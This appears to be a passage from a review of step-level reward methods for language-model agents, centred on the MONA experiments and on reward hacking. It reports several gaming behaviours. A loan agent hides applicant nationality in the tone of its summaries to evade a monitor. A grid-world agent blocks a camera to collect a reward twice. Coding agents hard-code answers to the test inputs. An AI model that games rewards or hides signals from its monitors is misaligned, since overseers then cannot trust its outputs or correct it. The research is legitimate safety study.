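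**Judging loan applications.** The agent summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, and the monitor almost never penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. MONA's agent ignored nationality and scored about as well as is possible without it.

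**Pushing a block past a camera**  
In a small grid world, the agent is meant to push one block into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. An agent that plans far enough ahead covers the camera with one block, pushes both blocks into the hole and gets the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA pushed in only one block. Its approval came from the values of a policy that already behaved correctly. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to finish the task at all, but at some planning distances it still behaved as intended.

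Both methods used exactly the same rewards in the two language-model environments, so the difference in their results must come from whether later rewards could influence the first step. This makes the comparison unusually clean, but the tasks are artificial, and the programming agent was prompted to perform badly so that it had room to improve.

MONA reduces performance when a good plan looks bad in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. Overseers would probably not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. MONA also doesn't stop single-step hacks. In the programming environment, an agent can still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems,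 because these can still do only limited harm. They advise better monitoring for now and intend MONA for much more capable systems.

### Step labels that contain the outcome

In another experiment directly relevant to step-level preference learning, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval of a loan summary with the reward from a rollout in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision. Although training still treated the summary as a separate step, the hacking returned. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to make the decision that nationality predicted.

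Most of the methods in the earlier sections, including tree search, IPR and iStar, also score steps by how runs end. If covering the camera leads to a higher reward, it becomes the preferred action. Step-level DPO can then learn the trick from the current step alone, because the preference label already reflects the run's outcome.

### Trusting the outcome or trusting the judge

Passing credit back from outcomes reinforces whatever raised the reward, including cheating. Approving each step on its own merits removes the incentive to cheat, but it requires a judge who can tell good steps from bad ones before seeing the outcome.

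Supporters of outcome rewards can point out that judges are easy to fool too. Cheng and colleagues' reward model gave "Happy Birthday" a high score, and a small supply of verified answers kept training on course. A step can also look helpful but turn out badly. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal to show human judges the simulated consequences of an AI's advice, so that they don't reward the advice just for being pleasant. Yang and colleagues note that accurate step rewards also require domain expertise and careful annotation.

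The case for approval is that people can fix an outcome reward only after they notice how an agent exploits it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final state lets agents find shortcuts along the way, and recommends rewarding individual tool calls. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites outside evaluations that found reward hacking in released models, including OpenAI's o3. Adding a monitor to the training reward may not help, since the loan agent learned to evade one. Farquhar and colleagues respond to the objection that judges make mistakes by arguing that a single step is usually easier to judge than a long strategy, and that designers can make the steps as small as the judge requires.

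Farquhar and colleagues rank several intermediate designs by safety. In the most cautious, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task. In a less restrictive design, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. Running the task in a simulator makes the score depend on outcomes again and removes most of the protection, and using the real final reward is ordinary reinforcement learning. As with Setlur and colleagues' provers, the score depends on who continues the task. An overseer who can't imagine completing the module rewrite won't approve it, even if the agent could do it well.

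The danger of passing credit back to earlier steps depends largely on whether the agent can influence the final check. WebShop compares the purchase with attributes that the agent never sees, and PURE's verified answers were fixed before training began. In such tasks, an agent can still reach a right answer by bad reasoning, but it can't change what counts as right. It can do so if it writes its own tests or if its reward comes from a person it has to persuade. More accurate credit for the earlier steps would then help it learn to cheat faster, so an independent check of those steps is worth some loss of performance.
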